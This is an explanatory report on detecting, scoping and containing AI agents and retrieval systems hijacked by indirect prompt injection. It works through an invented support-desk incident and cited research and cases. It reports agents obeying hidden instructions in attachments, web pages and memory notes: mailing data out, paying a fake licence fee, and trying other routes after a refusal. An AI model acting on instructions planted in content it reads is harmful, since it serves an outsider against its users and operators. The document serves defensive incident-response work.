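# Containing AI agents and retrieval systems after untrusted content has changed their behaviour

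## How untrusted content can take over an agent or retrieval system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that continues text, repeatedly chooses and carries out actions using tools, such as searching, reading files, querying databases or sending mail. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Many products combine the two. Businesses use these systems to answer customers, sort mail and write software, which involves reading a lot of untrusted content, meaning text or files that the system's operator did not write or check.

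Most of this content is harmless, but some of it carries instructions meant for the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone places instructions in content the system reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. They demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. When such an attack works, the system is compromised, meaning that untrusted content, not the user or operator, determines what it does. Responders have to stop the harm, work out how far it went and restore the service, often before they know which text was responsible.

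### The agent loop

In this invented example, a company runs a support assistant. Each customer message becomes a ticket, and each ticket starts a session, which is one run of the assistant from the customer's question to its reply. During a session the assistant reads the ticket, searches the company's documents, looks up the customer's record and sends mail. It can also queue jobs for a second agent to do later. All figures in the example are invented too.

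The assistant works in a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes each tool call as a round trip. The operator's program sends the model the ticket and a list of available tools. The model returns either a finished answer or a structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with. The program runs the tool and sends the result back with everything that came before, and the model again returns an answer or a request. The loop ends when the model's response contains no tool request. The support assistant might request a document search, then a record lookup, then an outgoing email.

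In these systems, the model only produces text, and ordinary code outside the model turns some of that text into actions such as a database query or a sent message. An operator can refuse or record requests in that code, but does not always control it. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the tool-call loop, and the operator's program usually sees the searches only after they have happened.

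OpenAI's coding agent Codex appends each tool result to the prompt (the text sent to the model) and queries the model again with the longer version (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Later turns of the conversation also include the earlier messages and tool calls. A sentence the agent reads in its second step is therefore still in the prompt at its twentieth, and Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that represents the conversation so far. An instruction from a web page could plausibly survive this replacement in altered form, and later prompts would then no longer contain its original wording.

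### How a retrieval system finds its passages

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the design, in which a language model consults a separate document store, for reasons unrelated to security. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes that knowledge hard to update and its answers hard to trace to a source. The document store helps with both problems.

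*Confundo* (2026) describes a preprocessing step, run in advance, that cuts each document into chunks of limited size and builds the index from them. A long attachment thus becomes many passages, perhaps one of which contains the harmful sentence. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. The vectors form the index. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the nearest vectors. It then joins the question and the passages into a single prompt, as *CleanBase* (2026) describes. The support assistant has an index of 200,000 passages and takes the best five for each question.

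A passage in that index can redirect the assistant only if it ranks among the five for something customers actually ask and the model then acts on it. *CleanBase* describes attack documents with one component to get the passage retrieved and another to make the model act on it. The attacker does not need to add many documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems in which an agent does the searching, cites a result in which five crafted documents made a system give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. That figure measures false answers and does not directly apply to an assistant that sends mail. Agents add a further risk because they may search several times before they finish, and each search could retrieve the passage.

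### Why a document can act as an instruction

Databases had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, careless code passes it along, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models may never get an equivalent. A model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process marks one part as command and another as material. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as it treats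 the recruiter's own request.

This failure can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated email client whose instructions forbid it to act on requests inside emails. Its only task is to summarise a friendly message about a team event, but the message asks the recipient to write back and confirm, and the client sends the confirmation.

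Zverev and colleagues measured how well models separate instructions from data. They take a small task whose answer is easy to spot, such as naming a group of crows, and place it once among the model's instructions and once inside the data. If the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model has carried out the task. Among the cases where the word appears when the task is in the instructions, the separation score is the share where it is absent when the task is in the data. For example, if the word appears in 1,000 cases with the task in the instructions, and in 400 of those with the task in the data as well, the score is 0.6. A model that never treated data as instructions would score 1. On a set of 9,160 such tests, no model achieved high separation, and careful prompting or further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the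 scores are out of date, but the definition still makes clear what "separating instructions from data" would mean.

Developers label each part of the prompt with a role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train models to rank the roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in five different role labels and trained a classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation in the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text,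 which an attacker controls, therefore had more influence than the operator's labels. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In the same experiments, a plain hidden command in a web page made all but one of the tested models leak a file in 2% of attempts or fewer (the exception was gpt-oss-20b, at 26%). So training does give some resistance, and David C's point about architecture does not settle how often attacks succeed. But the rate rose to between 56% and 70% when the researchers added text that sounded like a more trusted source. That fits their suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks more than where text comes from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written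 warnings are useful practice but create no hard security boundary. A responder should not rule out an injection just because the model did well on a benchmark.

### Content that acts once and content that stays

A web page that an agent opens influences that session. The prompt is discarded when the session ends, so the page has no further effect until an agent opens it again. A passage in a vector index can affect later sessions too, because the system itself keeps supplying it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) similarly classifies attacks by whether they take place within one model call, within one session or across sessions.

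A support desk is an easy target for lasting injections. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes an attacker who submits a document, such as a support ticket, through a legitimate channel that feeds the knowledge base. The passage then reaches every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that checks only what users type will miss it. Human reviewers may miss it too. Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences against injection mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters, and adds that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

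Some agents also keep notes in a memory, saving them in one session and reading them in another. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attack could persist if the model copied the injection into memory. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes the consequence as a step from factual errors to persistent control, because a saved note may contain a procedure that the agent later follows. Chu gives the example of a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly at either point.

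Short-lived effects can easily become lasting ones. An email that an agent reads only once can have a lasting effect if it leads the agent to save a note. In the support assistant, the second agent may also still have a queued job to do after the session ends. Responders therefore cannot assume that a short-lived source had only short-lived effects.

### Incident response and what agents change

Security teams already have a common vocabulary for incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of SP 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into six functions. Three of them run continuously and prepare for incidents. Govern sets the organisation's strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk, Identify establishes what the risks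 are, and Protect puts safeguards in place. The other three make up the response itself. Detect finds and analyses possible attacks, Respond acts on detected incidents, and Recover restores what they affected. Respond includes containment, which stops further harm before anyone knows or has repaired the cause, and eradication, which removes the attacker's entry points and ways of keeping access. Nelson and colleagues recommend feeding lessons back into all six functions as soon as they emerge, whereas the 2012 edition left them for a stage after the incident. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) maps the same functions onto AI systems and lists containment measures such as disabling tools and revoking leaked keys.

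Much of this carries over to agents unchanged. A Microsoft security blog post on AI incidents keeps the rule that responders stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. Investigation is harder, though. After an ordinary intrusion, investigators look for an altered file, a malicious program or a defect they can patch. After an injection, every file of the assistant may match the released version, because only the text that reached the model changed. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, reviews the common types of AI incident and observes that none of them necessarily involves malware, a stolen credential or a network break-in. For example, a chatbot revealing one customer's data to another looks like an ordinary successful request in the network logs.

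The access records also look normal. A credential is a password, key or token that lets the agent act on another service, and the support assistant's credentials are genuine. When a hidden instruction leads it to send a message, the mail server checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the message. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy", because someone without its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Microsoft notes in a description of its defences that phishing mail sent this way passes the standard checks for forged senders, because it comes from the user's account. NIST's definition of an incident refers to harm "without lawful authority". Here each separate call had technical authority, but nobody entitled to authorise the result had asked for it.

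Reproducing the event is also unreliable. The same prompt can produce different output on different days, and Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. They advise investigators to reconstruct events from logs rather than rely on rerunning the system. If a responder gives the suspect document to the assistant and nothing happens, that is only weak evidence that the document is harmless. The same variability later makes it harder to test a repair.

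### The morning of the incident

At the invented company, software automatically adds ticket attachments to the index so that later answers can use them. One attachment contains a hidden instruction to send mail to an outside address.

| What happened | Figure |
|---|---|
| Passages in the index | 200,000 |
| Passages the assistant retrieves per question | 5 |
| The attachment enters the index | 09:00 |
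| An alert reports mail to an unknown domain | 11:30 |
| Sessions between 09:00 and 11:30 | 400 |
| Sessions that retrieved the harmful passage | 12 |
| Sessions that sent mail to the unknown domain | 3 |
| Lifetime of an access token | 60 minutes |

In 388 of the 400 sessions, the passage was never among the five nearest to the customer's question, and the assistant worked normally. In the other 12, the instruction was in the prompt, and in 3 of those the model followed it by sending mail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. The remaining nine sessions sent nothing to the unknown domain, but the model may still have followed the instruction, because the assistant can also queue jobs for the second agent.

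An access token is a temporary credential that the assistant presents to the mail system and the customer database. Unless it is revoked, a token issued at 11:29 would work until 12:29, almost an hour after the alert. At 11:30 the responders have only the alert. They have to get the counts of 400, 12 and 3 from the logs, if the company kept the right ones.

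## Telling a compromise from an ordinary error

The alert at the invented company shows only that the support assistant sent mail to a domain nobody there recognises. A hidden instruction would explain it, but so would a garbled address, a customer who asked for the reply at a second mailbox, a careless change to the assistant's settings, or a stolen mail password. Each cause needs a different response, and some need no emergency measures.

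### What the definition covers

Untrusted content influences almost everything a RAG system writes, because retrieval exists to supply material. If a customer asks how long a refund takes and the assistant answers from a retrieved page, the page shapes the reply, but the assistant is still doing what the customer asked. If the assistant mails the customer's record to a stranger because of text on the page, it is doing a task that came only from the page.

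A session is compromised when the system pursues a goal or attempts an action that came from untrusted content and that neither the user nor the operator had given it. If the model tries to send an email and the surrounding code blocks it, no harm follows, but the content was still directing the model and may direct its next request too.

This definition does not depend on motive. Zverev and colleagues simulated an email client in which a friendly message determined what the client did, although nobody had attacked it. Microsoft's playbook instead defines prompt abuse as someone deliberately crafting inputs to make an AI system do things its designers did not intend. Microsoft's definition covers a user who types the request directly but not the friendly email. Intent matters later, but responders can rarely establish it in the first hour.

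Four other events can look much like a compromise in a mail log.

| Event | What determined the action | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Untrusted content that the system read in its normal work | A ticket attachment leads the assistant to mail records to an outsider |
| Model mistake | Nobody's instruction; the model misread or invented something | The assistant garbles an address and a stranger gets the reply |
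| User misuse | The user, who asks for something the operator forbids | A customer talks the assistant into revealing another customer's order |
| Altered prompt or setting | Whoever changed the operator's own instructions | A new system prompt has the assistant copy every reply to an outside address |
| Conventional intrusion | Someone with stolen or unauthorised access | An intruder sends mail with the assistant's password, and the model takes no part |

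An overwritten system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) resembles an injection because both give the model text the operator did not write. They differ in how the text reaches the model. An injection arrives in tickets, web pages or emails that the operator wants the model to read, whereas changing the system prompt takes write access that strangers should not have. Responders therefore look for a document after an injection, but for the account or flaw that allowed the change after a system prompt is overwritten.

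User misuse is hard to tell from a compromise at a support desk, because the users are strangers. A customer who types a forbidden request into a ticket affects only that session. If the same customer puts the same request in an attachment that gets indexed, any later session in which the agent follows it is compromised.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a retrieved document gives a refund period of 90 days when the real one is 30, and the assistant repeats the figure. This is an error, not a compromise, because the document contains no instruction and the assistant was doing the task it had been given. The company should remove the document whether or not someone planted it on purpose, but nothing suggests that the assistant will start using its tools on a stranger's behalf.

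That line blurs when a false statement implies an action. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fraudulent website posing as the documentation of a Python library. Its machine-readable metadata claims that a developer needs a $3 licence key to clear an error, and supplies a payment link. The metadata only makes a false claim, but a hidden part of the page also directs agents to make the purchase. Researchers at the security company built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, told it to help developers with coding problems, and ran it with 26 different models in a sandbox. The agent paid when running on four of them, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. Nobody had asked it to buy anything, so the page had set the action, whether through the claim or the hidden instruction.

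Zscaler's other test is harder to classify. A fake copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, carried hidden text telling models to treat it as the authoritative site, and the researchers asked each model which addresses were trustworthy. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake, each in a different setting, and none did when the researchers also supplied the official site. A model would give the same verdict whether it obeyed the hidden text or believed a convincing forgery. Because the page contained an instruction, a responder should probably assume a compromise until a test of the cause, described in a later section, shows otherwise.

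A model that reads an instruction and ignores it has not been compromised. The content still reached the model, though, so the session belongs on the list for checking. In the example, this may be true of the nine sessions that retrieved the passage but sent nothing to the unknown domain. The model's reply is poor evidence of whether it ignored the instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, read every answer from 5,200 runs in which 13 models summarised web pages containing real injections. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway, for example by switching to German.

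A session can be compromised even when the user would have approved the agent's action. Suppose a hidden line makes an assistant refund a delivery charge, and the manager later says she would have agreed to it. The session was still compromised, because nobody asked her. Her agreement reduces the harm, but it is no guide to what the same passage will do in the next session. If she had instead told an agent to set up a program by following its manual, she would have chosen to let the document direct the work, and a compromise would begin only where the manual led the agent outside that job.

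### Signals in the agent's behaviour

Responders seldom see the cause of an agent's behaviour directly, but they can compare its actions with its task. A ticket about a late parcel should lead to a document search, a record lookup and a reply to the customer, not a lookup of somebody else's record. However, agents sometimes take odd steps in ordinary work, and an attacker can ask for something that looks routine. The low prices in the payment scam may be deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 could avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agent spending limits. A rule based on payment size would miss them, but one that flags payees the company has never paid before might catch them.

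The support desk's best signal of a compromise is mail to a new address, because the customer's record gives a ready list of permitted ones. Mail to any other address needs an explanation, which may be innocent, such as the customer having changed email provider. The signal also fails if the attacker is a customer, because mail to that customer's own address would look normal even if it contained another person's data.

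Permission changes, such as a new mail-forwarding rule, wider database access or a disabled approval step, deserve attention because they outlast the session. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security recommends that users of coding agents check the agent's settings for a proxy or service address they did not set themselves. However, a changed permission does not show whether an injected instruction, an intruder or a hurried colleague caused it.

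Finally, a scanner may flag a file that the system retrieved. This alert alone is weak evidence of compromise because it concerns the file's content, not the system's behaviour. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further search services for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They checked all 31,206 matches, partly by hand and partly in groups, and confirmed 15,387, about half, as instructions meant for a machine. The rest were harmless uses of the same words, such as in tutorials or news articles. In their summarising test, models that received the page as plain text followed the injection in 3.9% of runs. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a phrase match would indicate a followed instruction about 2% of the time.

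That figure is only a rough guide, because the test measured summaries, not agents with tools, the sample included small models, and most of the injections were cruder than the imitations of trusted sources that Ye and colleagues tested. But it is a reason for responders to check the session's actions after a content alert, before they shut anything down. If the unknown mail domain appears in a passage the session retrieved but not in the ticket or the operator's instructions, the two signals together are far stronger evidence than either alone.

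### Microsoft's playbook and its flag for injected files

Microsoft's playbook has five steps: find out which AI tools people use, monitor their inputs and outputs, restrict what they can reach, investigate and respond, and keep all of this under review. The worked example begins with a finance analyst who follows an emailed link to a real news site. The text after the # sign in the link is an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the site, but the analyst's summarising tool puts the whole address into the prompt, so the model reads the instruction and slants the summary.

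The session is compromised, yet almost none of the signals above would appear. The tool called nothing unusual and contacted no new destination, and the article is clean. A responder who fetched the page again without the text after the # sign would find nothing wrong. Only a log of the full prompt would hold the evidence, which is a good reason for the playbook's monitoring step. Microsoft's listed outcome for that step, that hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries", is less convincing. Input filters can strip the text after a # sign, but the same request could sit in the article itself. The example also leaves out the harder problems with agents, since the summariser cannot send mail or run code and leaves no saved memory or queued job behind.

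Microsoft runs classifiers that look for attacks on Copilot, the assistant built into its office software. The audit record for each Copilot interaction lists the files and other resources that Copilot read. For each resource, Microsoft defines a yes-or-no field, XPIADetected, that records whether it detected a cross-prompt injection attack (its name for an indirect prompt injection) there. Security staff can search these results in a table in Defender, Microsoft's monitoring product, which includes a reference to the malicious SharePoint file. A separate field, JailbreakDetected, marks attacks that the user typed. A responder can therefore go from one flagged interaction to the file, and from the file to every other interaction in which Copilot read it.

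Microsoft says that Copilot ignores the instructions in a file once it has detected the attack. A "yes" flag therefore mostly marks a failed attempt, and successful injections are likely to be among the files marked "no". Defender's ready-made alerts cover less than the table does, because they are limited to attempts from risky users, network addresses or sessions. An ordinary employee who opens an injected file from the office may not trigger an alert, though the flag should still appear in the table.

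Microsoft warns that the audit logs for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio hold only an identifier for the conversation, not its text. A separate product tries to retrieve the text. Responders who want to know what the model read should check before an incident whether this works for their own agents.

### How often attackers use injection in practice

Attempted injections are common on the public web, but few successes have been publicly confirmed. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, and 95% of them came from 54 reused templates. Many had no criminal purpose, including 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from AI systems and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, and most of those targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to customer data.

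Google's threat researchers scanned a similar archive of the web and also found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and experiments by site owners. They saw few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither scan covered mailboxes, ticket systems or private document stores, so they provide little evidence about the channels a support desk depends on. Both would also miss a site that shows its injection only to AI agents.

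Some attempts are plainly criminal. In *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The team knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against a deployed reviewer. Similarly, SC Media reported that the wallet of the attacker behind the fraudulent Python site had received payments, but none for the small amount that the page asked agents to send. The money probably came from something else.

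TechRadar reports that Forever Security found a malicious file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents are designed to read files with that name as instructions. This one was disguised as engineering notes and directed the agent to install malware and send out session tokens. The researchers say they stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. They could not establish how the file arrived but suspect that a website put it there through the browser. They later reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that criminals on closed forums sell injection tools by subscription.

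Researchers' demonstrations show what is possible on a system the researchers set up. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four from about ten days in July. In one, Manifold Security showed that any browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's mail. No document or web page gave the model an instruction, so under the definition used here this was an ordinary software flaw, although it affected an AI agent.

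The lack of confirmed successes is somewhat reassuring, but victims may not notice an injection, may lack the logs to prove one, or may choose not to disclose it. Responders should treat injection as a real possibility and still look for evidence of it in each case.

### Lilli, where the instructions themselves were exposed

A system's behaviour can also change without an injected document. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published in March 2026, describes how the security start-up's own AI agent gained access to Lilli, the consulting firm's internal assistant, which answers staff questions from the firm's research. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of these stored users' searches in a database. Its code handled the values in each request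 safely but inserted the field names directly into the database command, which made SQL injection possible. After 15 attempts, guided by error messages, the agent was receiving live data.

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall wrote that the flaw allowed writing as well as reading. A single database command could have rewritten the instructions behind the advice that about 43,000 employees received. CodeWall wrote that an attacker might use this to distort financial models or remove safety rules, for example, but it did not report changing any prompt. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo classes the case as a conventional application flaw that reached an AI system, and notes that such an attacker has no need to trick the model, which would be following its instructions correctly.

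Such an attack would leave a different pattern from an injected passage. In the support example, the passage could affect only the 12 sessions that retrieved it, whereas an altered system prompt would have been present in all 400. A change of behaviour that begins at one moment and appears across unrelated questions points to the prompt, a setting or a new model version. Searching the index would then be wasted effort, and the quickest check is to compare the live prompt with the approved copy. CodeWall claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", but Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, objects that this depends on whether the company audits its database and keeps versions of its settings.

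CodeWall and McKinsey give different accounts of how much CodeWall got. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible. McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability, said it had fixed it within hours, and reported that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files were stored elsewhere and were "never at risk", so CodeWall had seen only a list of names.

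Kiledjian's criticism resolves part of the conflict between the two accounts. CodeWall did not separate what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took, while McKinsey's statement concerned only access, so both could be accurate. CodeWall published no payloads or screenshots that would settle the counts. It also had a product to sell, and McKinsey had clients to reassure. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the post before publication, and that the firm's disclosure policy amounted to permission to test. Kiledjian doubts that such a policy covers listing the contents of a live database.

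The claim that matters most to responders, that CodeWall had write access to Lilli's prompts, has the least independent support. It comes only from CodeWall, and McKinsey's statement does not mention the prompts. The claim is plausible because SQL injection often permits writing, and the lesson about where to keep prompts holds even if CodeWall exaggerated. But the Lilli case is evidence that someone could have altered an assistant in this way, not that anyone did.

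### When to act before the cause is certain

Responders at the support desk do not need to know which row of the table applies before they act. An injected passage, an altered prompt and a stolen password all call for stopping the outgoing mail. Containment is justified when something has left the system or changed outside it, the same thing could happen again, and the system still has the access it used. All three conditions hold at 11:30, because the mail has gone, the assistant is still answering tickets, and nobody has revoked its token.

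Unusual behaviour is more likely to indicate a compromise when it repeats across unrelated users. A model that garbles an address will rarely garble it the same way twice, so if three customers' sessions write to the same unknown domain, they almost certainly share a cause. A permission change that nobody admits making is also sufficient reason to treat the incident as a compromise, since the change may remain in effect after the session closes. By contrast, if a file is flagged but the agent has done nothing unusual, or if a wrong answer came from a false document, setting that file aside and reading the logs is usually enough.

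In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says that the impact of an injection grows with the AI's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. That is fair for most uses, but less so where people base payments or hiring decisions on the summaries.

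A false alarm has a price, which the example's figures make it possible to estimate. The assistant handled 400 sessions in two and a half hours, or 160 an hour. Three of the 400 sent mail to the unknown domain, a rate of 1.2 an hour. If the company stops all outgoing mail for an hour, it delays about 160 replies. If it does nothing and the compromise is real, it should expect about one more leak. Let *p* be the probability that the compromise is real, *L* the cost of one leak and *D* the cost of one delayed reply. Stopping the mail is worthwhile when

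*p* × 1.2 × *L* > 160 × *D*

At even odds of a compromise, a measure that delays 160 replies an hour is justified only if a leaked record is at least 267 times as harmful as a late reply. At one chance in ten, the leak has to be over 1,300 times as harmful. The responders still need to use judgement, because they do not yet know that the leak rate is 1.2 records an hour, and one large leak could matter more than the average. The choice of measure matters as much as confidence in the diagnosis. Suppose the company holds back only mail to addresses that are not on the customer's record, and this catches one legitimate reply in 20. The hold then delays 8 replies an hour, and the threshold at even odds drops from 267 to about 13. Because it delays so few replies, the responders can act on the first alert and look for the cause afterwards. The hold would not affect any jobs already waiting for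 the second agent, which may have tools of its own.

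## Working out what the agent could reach and what it did

Once the suspicious mail is on hold, the responders at the support desk still have to find out how far the compromise went. The engineer who will cut off the assistant's access needs different information from the manager who will warn customers.

### Reach, exposure and effect

Reach is everything the agent could have accessed. Exposure is the set of sessions in which the harmful content was in the model's prompt. Effect is what the agent did because of that content. At the support desk, the reach is every customer record the assistant's token can open, the exposure is 12 sessions, and the known effect is mail sent in 3 sessions.

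Responders need different evidence for reach, exposure and effect. They can work out reach from permissions and settings, even if no logs survive. For exposure, they need a retrieval trace, which records the passages the system fetched in each session. For effect, they need the records of the mail server, the database and any other service that carried out the agent's requests.

The word "exposed" causes much of the confusion, because security writers also use it to mean "vulnerable". Zenity, a security company, wrote in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), a press release about a flaw in a ChatGPT feature, that until the fix "any organization using Workspace Agents was exposed". A customer can't tell from this whether anyone in their organization encountered an attack. CodeWall and McKinsey's dispute over Lilli grew from a similar confusion.

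Reach is also the figure responders can produce earliest, and it is usually the largest, so they can easily report it as the damage in a first notice. Mistaking the known effect for the whole effect is probably worse. A company does this if it finds three emails and reports three affected customers before anybody has checked what the other nine sessions did.

Responders can check the three lists against one another. Every effect should involve a system on the reach list and trace back to an exposed session. If a session that never retrieved the passage also wrote to the unknown domain, either the trace is incomplete or the instruction has a second source. If the agent touched a system that is not on the reach list, the responders have missed a credential.

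### Listing the reach

Responders can build the list in this order, using the permissions that applied during the incident, which may differ from today's:

1. List the agent's tools, including those it rarely uses and those built into the platform it runs on.
2. Find the credential behind each tool, and whose permissions it carries.
3. Write down the data each credential opens and the recipients it can send to.
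4. List the other agents, queues and scheduled jobs that the agent can start.
5. List the stores it can write to and that some agent will later read, such as memory, the document index or shared files.
6. Repeat all of this for every agent or job on the list, as if it had been hijacked too.

A tool's description can understate what the agent could reach. The support assistant's lookup tool is meant to fetch the record of the customer who wrote in, but its token gives access to every record.

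| Tool | Intended use | What its access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Find the answer to the customer's question | Reading all 200,000 passages |
| Record lookup | Read that customer's record | Reading any customer's record |
| Outgoing mail | Reply to that customer | Writing to any address |
| Job queue | Hand over follow-up work | Starting the second agent, with whatever tools it has |

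The right-hand column shows what the agent could reach. The second and third rows together make a large leak possible, because one session can read a stranger's record and mail it out.

A different design would have made the list much shorter. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an approach from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In AWS's example, sales and finance staff share one agent for customer records. Each request carries the identity of the person asking, and the database checks it before returning anything. An injected instruction can make the agent request finance data during a salesperson's session, but the database rejects the request. At the support desk, the same design would limit each session to one customer's record instead of every customer's. AWS acknowledges that the filter on document search works in the application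 layer, and it recommends separate document stores where a company needs stricter isolation. Responders should therefore count a shared document store as fully reachable unless they can show that the filter held.

The agents and triggers on the list may belong to several vendors, so no single vendor's console is likely to show everything the agents could reach. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, people can run a workspace agent in ChatGPT or Slack, put it on a schedule, or trigger it from another program. Any of these could start the agent again after somebody has closed the chat window. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says large companies will have agents spread over different clouds, applications and models, and doubts that the industry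 has fully solved the problem of governing them together.

### Matching sessions to records

Once the responders suspect a particular passage, they search the retrieval traces for it. At the support desk, this narrows 400 sessions to 12. Without traces, the company has to treat all 400 as exposed, because any of them might have fetched the passage. At five minutes per session, an analyst would need more than 33 hours to read all 400, compared with one hour for the 12. If the company saved the search queries, the responders can partly make up for missing traces by rerunning them on a copy of the index as it stood that morning. A live index that has since gained passages may return a different five passages.

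They then collect every message, record lookup and queued job from the 12 exposed sessions and set aside whatever the customer's ticket explains. The remaining actions are the injection's effect, which may go beyond the three emails because the company found those by looking for one domain. A session might have written to a second unfamiliar address, or fetched another customer's record and put it in an ordinary reply. Queued jobs need checking too, since a job that carries the injected text also exposes the second agent's run.

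Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that an agent that gets a refusal without a reason tries to reach the same goal by other means. Brandwine was talking about agents in normal use, but a hijacked agent may well do the same, so responders who find that the mail server rejected a message should keep reading to the end of that session.

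The hardest part is often connecting a service's record to a session. The mail server's log may show only that the assistant's credential was used to send a message at 10:42. At 160 sessions an hour, about 13 start in any five minutes, so the time alone will not identify the right one. According to Clubic, Amazon logs each internal agent's actions under a different identifier from that of the employee who launched it. Responders also need a session number on each request to tell apart sessions of the same agent. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS has announced a new service that will give each of its customers' agents and sub-agents a verifiable identity.

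As with the support desk's mail, a valid credential does not show that an action was legitimate, so even good records may not reveal an attack. The security company BeyondTrust found two flaws, both since fixed, in a component of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. The flaws could give an attacker the credentials of a session's role. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, BeyondTrust warns that such an attacker's activity could look like the application's legitimate activity in AWS's logs.

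### How one saved note changes the count

Now suppose the assistant loads a shared memory at the start of every session, and one of the exposed sessions saved the hidden instruction there at 10:00. From then on the instruction is in every prompt, whatever the customer asks. The assistant handled about 240 sessions between 10:00 and 11:30, and all of them are exposed. If the 12 retrievals were spread evenly over the morning, about 5 came before 10:00, which brings the total to about 245 exposed sessions instead of 12.

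The count depends heavily on when the session saved the note, and would be about 90 if it had done so at 11:00. The count also keeps growing by 160 an hour after someone removes the attachment from the index, because the sessions no longer depend on the attachment. A search of the retrieval traces would still give 12, which is the correct count for the passage but far too low for the instruction.

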